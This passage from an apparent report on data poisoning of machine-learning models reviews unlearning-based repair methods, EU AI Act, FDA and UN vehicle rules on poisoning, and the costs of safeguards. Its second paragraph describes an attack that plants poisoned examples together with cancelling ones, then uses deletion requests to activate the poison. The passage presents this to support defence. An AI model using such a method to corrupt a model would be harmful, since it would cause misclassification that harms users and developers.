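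Other recent work reports faster repairs, but under favourable conditions. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates that removing about 1,000 detected examples from a text-summarising model takes 30 to 40 minutes. The procedure restores an earlier copy of the model if the quality of its summaries drops below 95% of the original level. This check protects the model's normal performance but cannot confirm that the poison is gone. For federated learning, *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) claims results comparable to retraining with far fewer resources. *MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison, found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and the setting.

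Deleting data can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who submits poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect. The attacker later asks the developer to delete the second group, perhaps under a privacy law, and the model starts to misclassify the attacker's target. Developers should therefore repeat their critical-case tests after large deletions as well as after adding data.

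### What the rules require

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning, but it requires developers to manage how they collect and label data and to consider the data's origin. Neither article specifies how many poisoned examples a model must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

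These duties are binding but do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The National Law Review notes that the Annex III uses include credit assessment and law enforcement. The annex's entry on credit excludes fraud detection, and its entry on biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A bank may therefore have different legal duties for its lending model and its fraud model, even if both are trained on data from the same customers.

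Most AI medical devices will have to comply by the 2028 date. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that they remain subject to the high-risk requirements, although the industry group had wanted medical-device law alone to cover them. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside those requirements, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

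Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act mostly do not apply to cars. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps a short list of provisions that apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes vehicles, and neither article is on it. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules under existing law.

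Carmakers must follow UN Regulations 155 and 156 in countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including those from suppliers. It doesn't name training-data poisoning, but a manufacturer could reasonably include it in the risk assessment. Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous version or reach a safe state if an update fails or stops partway. A poisoned model that installs correctly wouldn't trigger a rollback under this requirement alone.

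The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device seek approval in advance for specified changes. The maker submits a plan that describes each change, how it will test the new version and what risks the change creates. An update that fails the agreed tests can't go out under the plan, but a poisoned update that passes them could reach patients without another FDA review. The tests therefore need to cover critical cases. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA lists data poisoning among the threats that makers should consider. FDA guidance isn't binding, but US law requires makers of internet-connected devices to plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses.

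| Rule or guidance | How it treats poisoning | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Names data and model poisoning | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028; not directly for cars |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Doesn't name it, but covers the origin and quality of data | Same as Article 15(5) |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Names data poisoning | No |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Covers testing and control of updates | No, but makers must stay within an authorised plan |
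| UN Regulation 155 | Covers cyber risks without naming training-data poisoning | Yes, in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Covers the security of updates | Yes, in countries that apply it |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles | Mainly concerns errors and faults without an attacker | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Names and classifies poisoning attacks | No |
| *AI Data Security* (May 2025) | Covers maliciously modified data | No |

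The last document in the table, the NSA's *AI Data Security*, is joint guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends many of the measures described above, including provenance tracking and digital signatures. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten recommended practices, including integrity checks during storage and transport.

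### Which safeguards are worth the cost

A developer can estimate when a safeguard pays for itself. A measure that costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk of a $20 million failure breaks even if the chance of that failure would otherwise be 1% a year. For a $2 billion failure across a whole fleet of cars, the break-even chance is 0.01% a year. Nobody has good figures for how often poisoning happens, so the size of the possible loss is a better guide than any estimate of its probability.

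Some of these measures are useful even without an attack. Hashes also catch corrupted files, provenance records help to find a badly labelled batch, critical-case tests reveal weaknesses caused by too little data, and rollback helps after any bad update. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* lists data drift, which happens when conditions change after training, among the three main risks in the joint guidance. A hospital that buys a new scanner can expect some drift, whereas no confirmed poisoning attack has involved a medical device. A small hospital with a closed archive would therefore do better to spend money on local testing and monitoring before specialised poison filters.

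Measures aimed specifically at poisoning make more sense when a system learns from strangers' data and acts before anyone can check its answer. An insulin-dosing model that retrains on thousands of patients' devices is a good candidate for strict limits on contributors. A carmaker that uses only its own recordings faces less risk from strangers, but it should examine its labelling firms and any public neural network it builds on.
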